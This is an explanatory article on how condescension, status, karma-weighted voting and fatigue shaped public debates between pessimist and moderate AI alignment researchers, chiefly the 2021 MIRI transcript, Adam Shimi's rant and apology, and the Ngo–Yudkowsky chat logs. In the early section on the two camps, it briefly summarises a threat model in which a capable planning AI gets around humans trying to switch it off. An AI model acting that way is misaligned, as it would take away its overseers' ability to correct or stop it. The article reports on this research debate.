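# Tone, status and social dynamics in debates among AI risk researchers

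## The researchers, the forums and what they disagreed about

Since late 2021, researchers who agree that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone have argued in public over how hard that outcome is to prevent. Most of the argument concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Some people who took part, and some who stayed out, say that condescension, the standing of the people involved, distress and weariness all affected who spoke up. If critics stay quiet for social reasons, a shortage of published objections is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

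### The two camps

The pessimists think an AI catastrophe is very likely and that current alignment work will probably not prevent it. Their best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The moderates take the risk seriously but think present methods have a fair chance of working. In the debates of 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind, took this side. The labels are coarse, and the moderates disagreed among themselves on some points.

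MIRI's index of the 2021 debates summarises the only two technical disagreements a newcomer needs to know. One is about how a very capable AI must work internally. Yudkowsky argued that humanity will need a "pivotal act", some action that stops any later AI from destroying the world. He thought that only a system that searches through possible futures and picks the plans that score best could carry one out, and that such a system is dangerous by default. Soares explained the danger by analogy with a laser beam that must hit a small, distant target. The beam has to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors, and a plan of that kind would likewise have to get around humans trying to switch the machine off. Ngo doubted that this picture was much use for predicting what real systems would do. He was more hopeful about training AI on bounded tasks, with people rewarding good work.

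The other disagreement is about speed. Christiano held that systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were already the essential technology, and that more computing power would increase its effects gradually and predictably over decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build a general AI, and that when somebody found out, the result would be a surprise and would very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world. If Christiano was right, researchers could test their methods on weaker systems similar to the dangerous ones and fix what broke, but on Yudkowsky's view they might never get that chance.

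Much of the work the moderates did or defended was prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with current machine-learning methods without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. So the pessimists' technical thesis was also a judgment of their colleagues' work. Yudkowsky thought the field had made almost no progress, which is hard to tell people gently. This makes tone hard to study in these debates, because a reader who felt belittled may have been reacting to the wording, the claim itself, or both.

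### How the forums work

Most of the argument took place on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for readers of his essays on reasoning. The AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, hosts alignment research and restricts who can post.

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but according to the site's guide for new users, moderators review every first post and comment before it appears, and they hold writing about AI to a particularly high standard. A separate policy bars first-time writers from submitting any text produced by a language model. New users can also make only three comments a day at first, a limit that loosens as they gain karma, the score that a post, comment or user earns from readers' votes.

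In 2023 LessWrong's moderators asked for comments on a notice to newcomers that compares a first post to a university application. Raemon, a moderator, worried that the most scrupulous readers, who might well have written good posts, would become anxious and wait too long. Another commenter compared the notice to an orchestra audition and thought that a musician too timid to apply was not the orchestra's problem. After a week the moderators saw no obvious drop in the number of people submitting posts. They were rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met their standard. Christiano and Shah, however, were established figures, so if people like them held back, the review of first comments was not the reason.

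The Alignment Forum is far more selective. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of an FAQ from August 2021, says that only about 50 to 100 members could post without review. Working on alignment for a living was not enough to become a member. Usually, several existing members had to be excited about a person's work first. Everyone else could submit a piece for review, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains that everything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, where anyone past the first review can reply. The two sites keep separate karma.

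Being known helped a candidate join the Alignment Forum. In the thread *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who had approved several applications listed the usual routes, one of which was to be "someone whose name I recognize" for alignment work that the approver thought good. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a public complaint from 2021 by a researcher whom the moderators had turned down after what the complaint calls a "long and opaque process". The researcher had just published, with Owen Shen, summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. One complaint doesn't show that the process was unfair, but it does show that people wanted membership and could fail to get it, which made membership a visible sign of status in the community.

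Karma also affects which posts people see. According to the LessWrong FAQ, the front page ranks recent posts by age and score, so a post with more points stays near the top for longer. Votes from users with more karma count for more in that score. The FAQ's rationale is that this gives more influence to people who have earned the community's trust.

Users with more karma have more influence on a comment's score, and how much more depends on the kind of vote. According to jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*, a page of the site's wiki last edited in April 2024, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma and 2 points from a user with 1,000. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point at zero karma, 6 at 1,000, 13 at 100,000, and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. If twelve new users each give a comment an ordinary upvote, they add 12 points. A strong downvote from one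 user with 100,000 karma then subtracts 13, for a net change of −1. Two users with 1,000 karma each could cancel the twelve upvotes exactly by casting strong downvotes.

Yudkowsky's profile showed 161,470 karma in May 2026, which by that table makes his strong vote worth 13 points. This is not evidence of how he or anyone else has used strong votes.

Authors also have some power over their critics. A user with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban people from commenting there (50 karma is enough on posts that stay off the front page). When a comment is deleted, the site sends a private copy to the person who wrote it. Disputes over how moderators and authors should use such powers peaked between 2024 and 2026.

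### Stated norms, and the founder's weight

Under the forums' stated norms, tone should not matter much. The commenting guidelines ask people to explain rather than persuade, to give their own view without invoking authorities, and to be curious about those who disagree: "Don't just assume they're dumb or evil." The guide for new users says that the aim of a conversation is to find out what is true, not to win, and promises applause for anyone who admits a mistake. Readers can cast two votes on a comment, one for whether they want to see more writing like it and one for whether they agree, so a good argument for an unpopular view can still score well. Top-level posts had only the first kind of vote when the moderators wrote the guide.

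The moderators also tell newcomers to argue about ideas, not people, and to be careful when assuming motives. Forum users call this staying at the object level, which means discussing the technical question rather than the conduct, motives or standing of the people disputing it. This preference counts against condescending remarks, but also against people who object to them, because a complaint about someone's manner is itself a comment about a person. A researcher who felt talked down to could answer the technical point and ignore the condescension, or object to the condescension and appear to have no answer to the technical point.

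Yudkowsky has a unique position on LessWrong. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, about 700 posts on how to reason, and the site grew up around their readers. Regular users expect newcomers to know the main ideas in the Sequences, and moderators may reject a submission that makes a mistake the posts cover. Yudkowsky therefore wrote much of the standard by which arguments on the site are judged. He also set up LessWrong as the property of MIRI, which had a different name at the time. When he calls an argument confused, readers have reasons beyond the comment itself to believe him.

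Participants disagree about how far this goes. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, an open feedback thread from December 2023, one participant complained of "hero-worship" and suggested that the site hide usernames by default and delay showing vote counts. Another replied that Yudkowsky very rarely comments and that frequent commenters do not attract much worship. That reply is reasonable about comment threads but weaker on influence in general, since Yudkowsky's essays are required background whether or not he comments, and his posts do draw attention. One from April 2026 had 672 points a month later.

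### How tone might keep people out

There are four plausible ways the tone of an argument could stop someone from taking part in it. They affect different people and would leave different evidence.

The most familiar reason for not objecting in public is fear for one's reputation. Alignment is a small field, and future colleagues, employers and funders may well read the thread in which a leading figure calls a researcher's objection foolish. Researchers who fear this still object, but in private. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher and critic of MIRI's views, wrote the first long answer in the 2023 feedback thread. Turner felt some dread at posting it because it might lose him "social capital" with the moderators, but he posted it anyway.

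Deference doesn't require fear. People defer when they move their beliefs toward someone else's because of who that person is, apart from the arguments given. A reader who finds a flaw in a famous person's reasoning may conclude that they have misunderstood it. An author who sounds sure, and a little impatient with doubters, encourages that conclusion because certainty is easy to mistake for evidence. Deference is the hardest of the four to detect because it produces agreement, or at least no objection in public or in private.

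A blunt forecast that everyone will die can distress even people who have no objections, enough that they avoid the subject. One participant in the feedback thread, explaining why so few people bet on extinction, wrote that the topic is grim and can only be discussed with a certain detachment. Tone may matter less than content here, because politeness does little to make a prediction of extinction less distressing.

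Veterans of these debates stop arguing out of exhaustion, when they have made the same point many times and feel that nobody listened. "Why bother?" Turner asked in the same thread, adding that experiments seemed to count for nothing with some people, and that those who lost one philosophical argument would reach for another. Exhaustion should show up as a long record of comments that thins out or ends, whereas someone with too little standing to risk an objection would have left no such record.

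Two things other than tone could also explain the silence, and one is lack of time. A careful public reply can take hours, and a researcher with colleagues nearby can often make more progress by talking to them. The 2021 conversations ran on and off from early September to late November, and few people can spend that much time on a disagreement.

The other rival explanation is that the two camps disagree so deeply on substance that no amount of courtesy would bring them together. One person who replied to Turner argued that both parties had spent years on the topic, so it was hardly surprising or blameworthy that a short chain of comments changed neither's mind. A later commenter in the thread rejected this as an explanation that "makes us feel good but ultimately isn't true", and recalled several quick changes of mind on questions that had taken months or years of thought. Turner's own complaint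 at least partly supports the explanation, because much of it concerns problems that an apology for tone would not settle: people who will not bet on their beliefs, and theories that make no testable predictions until AI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capability, has begun.

But substance and manner are hard to separate. One defender of the pessimists' theory answered that it gives good reasons to expect no blatant warning before it is too late, so demands for immediate bets read like "tactical social attacks", made unintentionally by people who ought to know better. Turner regarded his request for evidence as ordinary, but it felt like a trap to the other side, and this could happen without rudeness from either.

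The evidence is of three kinds: comment threads, chat logs and first-person accounts. Comment threads show who replied to whom and in what words, but not who read the exchange without replying. The 2021 chat logs come closer to how these people talk to each other. MIRI describes them as deliberately raw, but somebody still prepared them for readers, and they appeared on LessWrong in an edited sequence, Rob Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*. First-person accounts are the only direct evidence of motive, but they are also the easiest to dispute. Another writer in the 2023 thread reported no longer posting strange ideas on LessWrong for fear of a discouraging reception, and gave a hurtful comment as an example. One reply expressed surprise and described the site as extremely open to odd ideas. Another said that the comment objected to a poor style of argument, not to the idea.

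One participant argued to Turner that votes could stand in for testimony, since people vote often and with little effort, and Turner's critical posts had drawn hundreds of upvotes. But scores weight people by karma, and when a different participant asked what the silent majority believed, counting "by people not Karma", nobody in the thread could say. The writer who had stopped posting strange ideas also mentioned giving negative feedback only when asked, as the moderators had done in December 2023. People who left before then, or who never commented, are mostly missing from the record, though their reasons would settle the question.

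## November 2021: the quarrel over calling most alignment work "fake or pointless"

### The question-and-answer session

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky invited a group of people into a private chatroom to question him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking people can do. MIRI (2021) published a lightly edited transcript on 11 November, shortly before the longer debates that Bensinger edited. Commenters on the transcript ended up arguing about how Yudkowsky talks about other people's research and which ways of talking about him were acceptable.

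The session's format removed one obstacle to frankness, because everyone except Yudkowsky was anonymous by default and he promised that neither he nor MIRI would know who had written what. In return, he asked participants for thoughts they really held rather than guesses about what someone else might object. When one of them asked how long the room would stay open, he said he could come back a couple of days later for leftover questions, but that he had planned to answer "until I got tired". He was talking about that afternoon, so the remark isn't evidence that he was weary of the debate.

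The first point in MIRI's own summary of the session is that the situation looks "incredibly grim" to Yudkowsky. When a participant asked how he would redirect researchers if he were their dictator, he said his first thought was that he didn't know. He saw no way to win through hard work alone and thought people could only prepare for some unforeseen miracle. He described this as trying to die with more dignity, and wrote a whole post around that phrase the following April.

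The quarrel began after someone asked him how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth. He answered that things looked very grim. He said almost everybody was failing to engage with the hard central problems and doing work that would predictably be no use against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The papers taught him nothing he could not have said before they were written. He blamed incentives, because people like projects that they know will succeed and yield a publishable paper, and he thought this preference ruled out real research from the start. He also thought more money would mostly buy more low-quality work.

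Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He thought Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ideas, and although he considered them all wrong, he said ten more people like Christiano might make something go right. He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late", but thought Olah was unusual in doing work that led towards anything important at all. He also credited Stuart Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem (how to build an AI that will let people switch it off) and some useful ideas from people at MIRI. The rest, which was most of the field's work, seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

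Even Yudkowsky's compliments to Christiano and Olah came with a dismissal, and anyone he hadn't named could infer that he considered their work fake or pointless. Elsewhere in the session, though, he gave reasons for rejecting families of methods, if not particular papers. One participant proposed using AI only on well-specified tasks, with people approving an action once they understood why it was good, and asked for "devastating critiques". Yudkowsky replied that no AI restricted in that way could do anything powerful enough to save the world. He said an AI that designed molecular machines might be powerful enough, but nobody could reliably check the consequences of the DNA sequences it produced. When someone suggested giving the human checkers AI assistance, he answered that he had seen no plausible account of how steps people can check would add up to a powerful and trustworthy result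 that they can't check directly. Researchers working on such methods could at least try to answer that objection.

Several participants disagreed with Yudkowsky. One said he undervalued small problems, because big problems get solved by solving many small ones. Steve Omohundro, who let MIRI publish his name, argued over several long messages that mathematical proofs could keep AI systems within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what theorem could possibly show that, and Omohundro cheerfully kept arguing and cited references.

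Another participant, more careful, asked whether Yudkowsky really expected molecular machines to be achievable, and why. Yudkowsky replied that the case for them was even stronger than the "extremely slam-dunk" case for superintelligence. He added that people unconvinced by Eric Drexler's first book on the subject were not convinced by the second either, because they had already shown themselves immune to sensible arguments. The participant wrote back that they had been expressing curiosity, not scepticism, and added a smiley. That may have been true. But if Yudkowsky's answer did make doubt harder to admit, fear for their reputation can't be the reason, because the participant was anonymous.

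In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it. He included no similar caution there about telling researchers that their work is pointless.

### Shimi's rant

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who also mentored newcomers, posted a long comment that he labelled a rant. He said he would have liked to write it more calmly, but there was a "taboo on criticizing MIRI and EY [Yudkowsky] too hard" on the Alignment Forum, and he could only overcome it when he was annoyed enough. He had had these thoughts for quite some time.

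Shimi was annoyed that Yudkowsky dismissed everyone else's work, and that the forum took the dismissal so seriously given MIRI's own record of choosing research only very indirectly related to alignment. He said that some of the field's first and brightest thinkers had followed the puzzles that fascinated them and called everyone else fakers, then, when they found they were making no progress, declared that everyone else was still wrong too. Ben Pace, another participant, asked him to make a positive case for how prosaic alignment would lead to success. Shimi replied by describing the harm he thought the dismissals did.

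Shimi's first complaint was that the dismissals gave researchers nothing to fix. He argued that if Yudkowsky could see flaws in all these approaches, stopping at "that's not going to work" wasted a chance to correct them. Shimi said that he did not much mind the disagreement itself and wanted more comments and more back-and-forth. Another commenter agreed and suggested that MIRI's core staff meet for an hour a month, work as hard as they could on a problem, and pay someone to post a transcript, with no obligation to answer comments. The complaint is about half right as a description of the session. People working on human oversight got an argument they could answer, but people whose papers Yudkowsky thought "predictable" did not learn which papers he meant.

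Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had already explained himself. One linked to Yudkowsky's detailed 2018 critique of Christiano's main proposal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to the Sequences. He knew that at least a few people who talked about prosaic alignment had not read them, and imagined that he would feel exasperated in Yudkowsky's place. But he also said that the Sequences contain only the habits of thought behind a critique of prosaic alignment, not a specific critique. An author can't easily learn from them what is wrong with a 2021 experiment.

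Shimi had better, firsthand evidence for his claim about newcomers. He had mentored three people who could think well about alignment but believed they first needed advanced mathematics, because MIRI's older research was so mathematical. He had to talk each of them out of it. But he was mainly describing deference to a prestigious kind of work, which can happen without any rudeness. A politer Yudkowsky with the same research record might have had the same effect on them.

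The remaining charge was that MIRI's attitude had for years repelled outsiders, especially machine learning researchers. Some of them had told Shimi that any conversation about alignment had to begin by disavowing MIRI's contempt for experiments. He thought this was a big reason people had not taken alignment seriously. He named none of these researchers, and he explained the behaviour of a whole profession from a handful of conversations. The attitude he described also long predated the session, so the word "fake" could not have caused it.

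Shimi also reported that after he posted, people had thanked him and some had written privately to say that they were just as annoyed. They felt that Yudkowsky had ignored their results or called them trivial, when the results had surprised everyone else, including the researchers themselves. Shimi later put their number at "a couple of people". They didn't give their names in the thread, which fits his talk of a taboo, but people sent private messages for other reasons too. One person wrote to Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, because they were puzzled that he had responded to Shimi's comment with a "+1".

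### Bensinger's defence of harsh verdicts

Bensinger explained that he had given the comment a "+1" because he wanted to dispel any impression that criticism of Yudkowsky was unwelcome, and because he liked people to blurt out what they were thinking, within limits. He did not mean that the comment was unusually good. He said that disagreements are often tied up with emotion and a general sense of what a group is like, and that people who hide this end up arguing about things that would not change their minds. He also called the transcript the first part of a much larger effort by MIRI to share its views.

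When Shimi listed the prosaic work that excited him, Bensinger went through the names. Yudkowsky had liked Wentworth's post on whether neural networks learn the same concepts as people, and had asked for it to be included in MIRI's newsletter. Christiano and Armstrong were among the few people he had praised in the session, and MIRI was helping to pay for Armstrong's research. Evan Hubinger, also on the list, worked at MIRI. The fifth item was work by people at EleutherAI, an open research group, on language models as simulators. So perhaps the two sides hardly disagreed about which work was best.

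Bensinger argued that they disagreed about whether the best work was anywhere near good enough. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought that no research, including MIRI's own, had made much progress compared with the size of the problem. Bensinger said Shimi had turned this into a status contest between MIRI and everyone else, and was arguing over how to rank things that were all "wildly insufficient". He also said Shimi had misstated Yudkowsky's words. Yudkowsky had described work that *seemed to him* to be *mostly* fake *or* pointless *or* predictable, and had not called everyone else a faker. Those three words, if true, would mean very different things about a field.

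Bensinger then wrote that it is all right to believe your own field is in a bad state, and that social pressure against saying or even thinking so is part of why many sciences are unhealthy. He said that Yudkowsky held his view in good faith and that reasonable people could reject it without looking for a flaw in his personality. He wanted people who disagreed to respond with arguments rather than ask who Yudkowsky thought he was or say that his opinion would have bad social consequences. He agreed with Shimi that many people were too deferential to community leaders. To fix this, he proposed shifting more of the conversation to the object level and making the arguments there as good as possible.

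This is a strong case, because if researchers may only say encouraging things about their field, their encouragement carries no information, and if the field is failing they will find out late. It also answers Shimi's worry about deference in the right way, since readers can examine an argument but can do little with a complaint about somebody's influence. But the verdict he was defending contained little argument, and researchers can't respond on the substance to a claim that many unnamed papers are fake.

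Bensinger made an exception for "unsolicited harsh put-downs of a particular researcher's work", where he saw more value in caution. Yudkowsky's remarks on Christiano and Olah were harsh and aimed at particular researchers, although he was answering a question and praised both men in the same sentences. In a small field, it is also hard to separate criticism of the field from criticism of individuals, since most of the researchers being criticised could guess that they were included.

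### A better argument in milder words

The thread soon produced the sort of discussion both men said they wanted. Shimi had called the debate one-sided because every researcher he knew, apart from Yudkowsky and a core group at MIRI, thought prosaic alignment was possible. He compared this to the founders of cancer research deciding that experiments on cells could never cure cancer, yet keeping their authority. One commenter instead compared Yudkowsky to someone worried about ageing. People kept telling this person that they agreed and then proposing radiotherapy for cancer, which might work very well and still leave everybody to die of old age.

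Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had not called prosaic alignment impossible. They took him to mean that it was doomed, which depends partly on how hard the problem is and on whether people are likely to solve it in time. He had said in the session that a rival would build a dangerous AI within three months to two years of the first project, so any safe method much slower than that would arrive too late.

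Vaniver, another commenter, supported the pessimists with an analogy about building a bridge to the moon. An engineer who notices that steel is too weak might work on stronger metals, and would make measurable progress by building taller and taller towers. But the moon moves relative to the earth, so no single rigid bridge can reach it, however strong the metal. Vaniver applied the point to research on teaching robots to understand what the people around them want, arguing that such work might well make the world better in the short run without addressing the problems that only very capable AI will pose.

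That is roughly Yudkowsky's charge of pointlessness, with a reason and without the insult. Shimi later listed Vaniver's comment among the best in the thread, along with Wentworth's on the Sequences and two of Bensinger's. He could evidently listen to the pessimists' case. He told Pace that their exchange with Bensinger had made him consider what a story of success would look like, when before he had asked only whether the field was making progress. He found their way of putting the question "way less aversive" than Yudkowsky's.

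This is some of the clearest evidence in the episode that wording had an effect of its own, because Shimi met much the same demand in two styles and said which one made him think. The evidence is limited, since Pace and Bensinger also gave him more explanation than the session had, and he was reporting on himself in a friendly moment. But an earlier remark of his supports the same conclusion. When the commenter with the ageing comparison asked how likely Yudkowsky's worldview was to be right, Shimi declined to give a number. He said he did not understand the view well enough, and was so annoyed by Yudkowsky's statements that any estimate would be biased against it. By his own account, then, the annoyance made him a worse judge of the argument, though it did not stop him from writing at length.

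### What each side conceded

The hardest argument was over Shimi's claim that MIRI had contempt for experimental work and for anything other than decision theory and logic. Bensinger called this obviously false. MIRI had announced four and a half years earlier that it was moving resources away from its older mathematical programme, and had later described new research that relied heavily on software experiments. He suspected that Shimi did not really believe the claim and was venting. Shimi replied that he did believe it, with slight caveats. One caveat made an exception for the work of Redwood Research, a new organisation that ran alignment experiments and that Yudkowsky had not ruled out working with, and Bensinger did not consider that caveat slight.

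Another commenter, identified in Shimi's later list of good comments as Rohin Shah, told Bensinger that he was not modelling very well how MIRI looked from outside. Most of what MIRI had published was close to decision theory and logic. It had once run a machine learning programme, but had given it low priority, and the people on it had left. (One of them commented that they had left for personal reasons and that this was no indictment of MIRI.) All Shah knew about the secret programme was that it involved programmers in Haskell, a language popular with mathematicians. Outsiders had also seen a few lukewarm remarks about experiments and Yudkowsky's frequent statements that nearly everyone in machine learning was pursuing a dead end. Shah did not particularly agree with Shimi's view, but he was not surprised that someone could honestly come to hold it.

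Another commenter suggested that the misunderstanding arose because Shimi thought MIRI disliked experiments as such, whereas Bensinger thought MIRI disliked the experiments people were running and would welcome ones whose results it couldn't predict. Bensinger accepted much of this. He agreed that it was mostly MIRI's job to explain its views, decided that Shimi's comments contained less hyperbole than he had assumed, and apologised to Shimi for jumping to conclusions. Shah also apologised, for misreading Bensinger.

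Shimi made the largest concession. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that nearly all alignment research was worthless and that the people doing it were only pretending to care. He now thought he should have taken him to mean that the work might be new and interesting but did not bring a solution significantly closer. The correction was fair, since nobody in the transcript accuses anyone of conscious pretence. But "fake" is an odd word for research that is sincere and interesting but insufficient. Shimi got the milder reading from Bensinger, who was careful to present it as his own model of what Yudkowsky thought.

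Bensinger also objected to the form of the comments. Shimi had put a warning at the top and then mixed his feelings with claims of fact, so readers without the background could come away with false beliefs about real people. The upvotes did not show whether this had been useful, because readers might have been endorsing the frustration or the facts. Shimi thought it a bit unfair to suggest that he had written things he did not believe, but he added notes to his three angriest comments asking readers to put "I feel like" before each judgment. He then took a break, saying that he had started the thread when he was close to burning out from working through his holidays, and that he wanted to continue the conversation when he returned.

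### The apology, and the objection to it

Shimi later posted a formal apology and thanked Richard Ngo for convincing him to write it. He called his comments "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". He said he had misread the sentence about the desert because it fitted his stereotype of MIRI, and had added an unrelated attack on MIRI's research. He admitted that writing aggressively is an easy way to make prose feel snappier. He now thought his real quarrel over status was with casual readers who treated the opinion of Yudkowsky and MIRI as very strong evidence without looking at the arguments. He had attacked Yudkowsky because a famous person was an easier target than a crowd of unseen readers. He thought he should instead have briefly asked why Yudkowsky considered the work fake, pointless or predictable.

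Shimi said that one of the saddest failures, which he credited Ngo with pointing out, was that he had made it harder and more unpleasant for Yudkowsky and MIRI to share their views, because they now had to fear that kind of reaction. He had begun by complaining that the pessimists' manner drove people away, and he ended by apologising for possibly doing the same to them. He also edited the original comment to send readers to the apology instead.

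Later, once the recorded debates were also public, a commenter who did not usually write on LessWrong replied that the apology was "an unhealthy obeisance". The commenter accused Yudkowsky of often trying to lower the status of people who disagree with him, and described his writing as often "optimized to exploit intellectual insecurity". The commenter said that he praised his own expertise, appealed to a fictional society of geniuses who would agree with him, and belittled other people's contributions by calling them fake or saying he had already thought of them. The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's claims might be true and that Shimi's original comment had not been perfect, but thought that anger was a rational response and that Shimi had instead ended up humbled for caring too much about status. Another participant agreed with the criticism of the fictional geniuses, because an author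 can make an invented world differ from the real one in almost any way.

Parts of the session fit this description. Yudkowsky said that he foresaw many dead ends that others did not, and that he learned nothing new from papers in the field. But he also said that he did not know what to try himself, and that the simplicity of the systems now showing general abilities had been a very unpleasant surprise to him. The accusation is also about his intent. A transcript can't show whether he meant to make people feel small or, as Bensinger maintained, was reporting what he thought, though the effect on an insecure reader might be the same either way.

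Shimi's apology mostly corrected real errors. He had wrongly attributed to Yudkowsky a charge of deliberate fakery, and had overstated MIRI's hostility to experiments. He withdrew those claims, but he was still not sure that he agreed with the milder version of Yudkowsky's verdict, and he still felt that MIRI had had a big influence on newcomers who avoided experiments. Nor was he simply submitting to the more powerful side, since Bensinger had already apologised to him and Ngo, one of the moderates, had persuaded him to write the apology.

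The objection is more convincing about how each man fared. Shimi included disclaimers in his criticism, added more afterwards, publicly listed his faults and directed readers away from what he had written. In the same thread, Yudkowsky's defenders explained what he must have meant by "fake", and nobody persuaded him to say that he should have chosen a different word. Part of that difference was deserved, because Shimi had made checkable claims about particular people and some were wrong, while Yudkowsky had offered an opinion and marked it as one. But most of Shimi's apology concerns tone, and the thread held him to a stricter standard on tone than it held Yudkowsky. A researcher who was annoyed by the transcript and read all the comments could reasonably have concluded that objecting in a private message would be less trouble than objecting in public.

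## Late 2021 to March 2022: differences of style in the recorded debates

### How MIRI ran the debates

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their main debate in September 2021, about two months before the comment-thread quarrel over the word "fake", but MIRI published it only after that quarrel. They typed to each other live on Discord, a chat service, while a few other researchers read along and sometimes commented. Soares moderated. He shared most of Yudkowsky's views, but Ngo thanked him for "well-timed and useful" interventions. Sessions lasted about four hours with breaks. Between sessions, Ngo wrote summaries, and Yudkowsky and Soares commented on them.

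Before publication, MIRI fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but it did not change the arguments. Christiano, Shah and others joined in later logs. In March 2022 MIRI opened a closing discussion on LessWrong, where one reader noted that the site's word count for the whole series was 198,846. Reading the series at 250 words a minute would take more than 13 hours.

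The live chats also include remarks that people would have phrased more carefully in an essay. In the second log that Ngo and Yudkowsky published, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars reached the market. In a follow-up dated 14 November, he called this "incautiously put" and suggested saying instead that it would not surprise him. He also noticed afterwards that Ngo had come with questions while he himself had come with points to make, so he sometimes seemed to be dodging the questions.

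### An argument that went in a circle

For much of that second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what counts as evidence for expected utility theory, which describes a decision-maker that weighs each possible outcome by how desirable and how likely it is. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained until it could solve many new problems would tend to plan in roughly this way, and much of his pessimism rested on that. Ngo asked him which successful predictions had come from the theory.

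Yudkowsky answered that his theory's predictions were mostly things everyone already knew, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them from making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo thought this was too easy. He said that clever people had often overrated an elegant theory because it fitted the data they already had, and that predictions made in advance were nearly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said that someone who rejected his theory because it lacked new predictions would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

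Both positions are respectable, and two people could have debated them at length without ill feeling. This debate was harder because Yudkowsky also appealed to experience that Ngo did not share. He said that to grasp utility as he did, Ngo would need "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", and that the ability to skip the exercises and adopt the conclusion was "dramatically missing from many non-Eliezers". He said the typical effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had never used a deep generalisation that really worked, so trying to pass on the source of his knowledge felt "doomed". In an earlier session he had told Ngo that he finally understood the idea while writing an unpublished story about time travel.

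This account of how Yudkowsky came to his views may be accurate, but Ngo could not check it and could only defer or keep asking. In the earlier session, he had offered to turn off "skeptical-discussion-mode" and just try to learn. In the argument about predictions he kept asking, and Yudkowsky told him he seemed to want "some particular kind of public obeisance".

Soares then said he sensed that the discussion was going in a circle, and proposed that Yudkowsky and Ngo each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness is something I find painful to type out". Ngo called the paraphrasing a good suggestion but was also happy to change the subject, so they moved on and skipped an exercise that would have shown whether either understood the other. A few minutes later Ngo said that the format was probably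 reaching diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought it only needed somebody to shut down digressions into abstraction. Ngo replied that much of the argument depended on some of those abstractions.

### "This isn't sane"

The new subject was how governments would react to advanced AI. Yudkowsky predicted incompetence, citing the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests. Ngo said that one could also draw the lesson that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know what to do when people talked like this. He called it "absurdly, absurdly optimistic" and a little later wrote, "This isn't sane."

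Soares immediately warned Yudkowsky about ad hominem and added that Ngo might not be doing the insane thing Yudkowsky was imagining. Ngo explained that he had raised the lesson to point out that Yudkowsky seemed to pick the pessimistic reading each time. He wasn't offering it as his "mainline prediction", meaning what he expected to happen.

Yudkowsky then argued that Ngo's principle did not describe the testing ban well, because the ban caused more harm than it prevented, and that if governments behaved as Ngo suggested, they would already have banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. "Well, I didn't!" Yudkowsky answered. He had not realised that lockdowns were an option. This admission was useful because it meant that at least one government response had been more drastic than his pessimism allowed for. But Ngo changed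 the subject from Covid almost immediately, and neither worked out what the admission implied.

About half an hour after the remark about sanity, Ngo asked to finish in ten minutes because he was "starting to feel a bit sleepy". It was almost one in the morning where he was, judging by the time difference they had discussed when arranging the session. While he thought about where to go next, he asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with an essay by Christiano on how fast AI would take off. In his answer, Yudkowsky returned to the earlier quarrel. "Surely you, being the evenhanded judge that you are," he wrote, must have demanded advance predictions from Christiano's essay too. He said he disliked certain kinds of criticism because people made them so selectively.

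It was a fair question, since Ngo ought to have held both theories to the same standard. But Yudkowsky asked it sarcastically at the end of a long session, when Ngo was tired, and Ngo did not respond to it. He wrote that he now had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, had not changed his mind much, and expected to shift somewhat after thinking them over. They agreed to continue with written pieces. Yudkowsky, who had asked several times for concrete examples, said he was a little surprised at how badly he had stuck to them himself.

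### Complaints of being misread

Yudkowsky often felt that people were attributing views to him that he did not hold. When Ngo asked him to set out his beliefs about how governments would respond to AI, he objected that the suggestion that he knew such things in detail "feels like I'm being weakmanned", meaning that he was being given a weaker position than his own. Ngo said he was only trying to guess what Yudkowsky's view ruled out, such as deep cooperation between the United States and China before any AI disaster. Yudkowsky agreed that he would be sceptical of that. The misunderstanding lasted about two minutes because Ngo narrowed the question.

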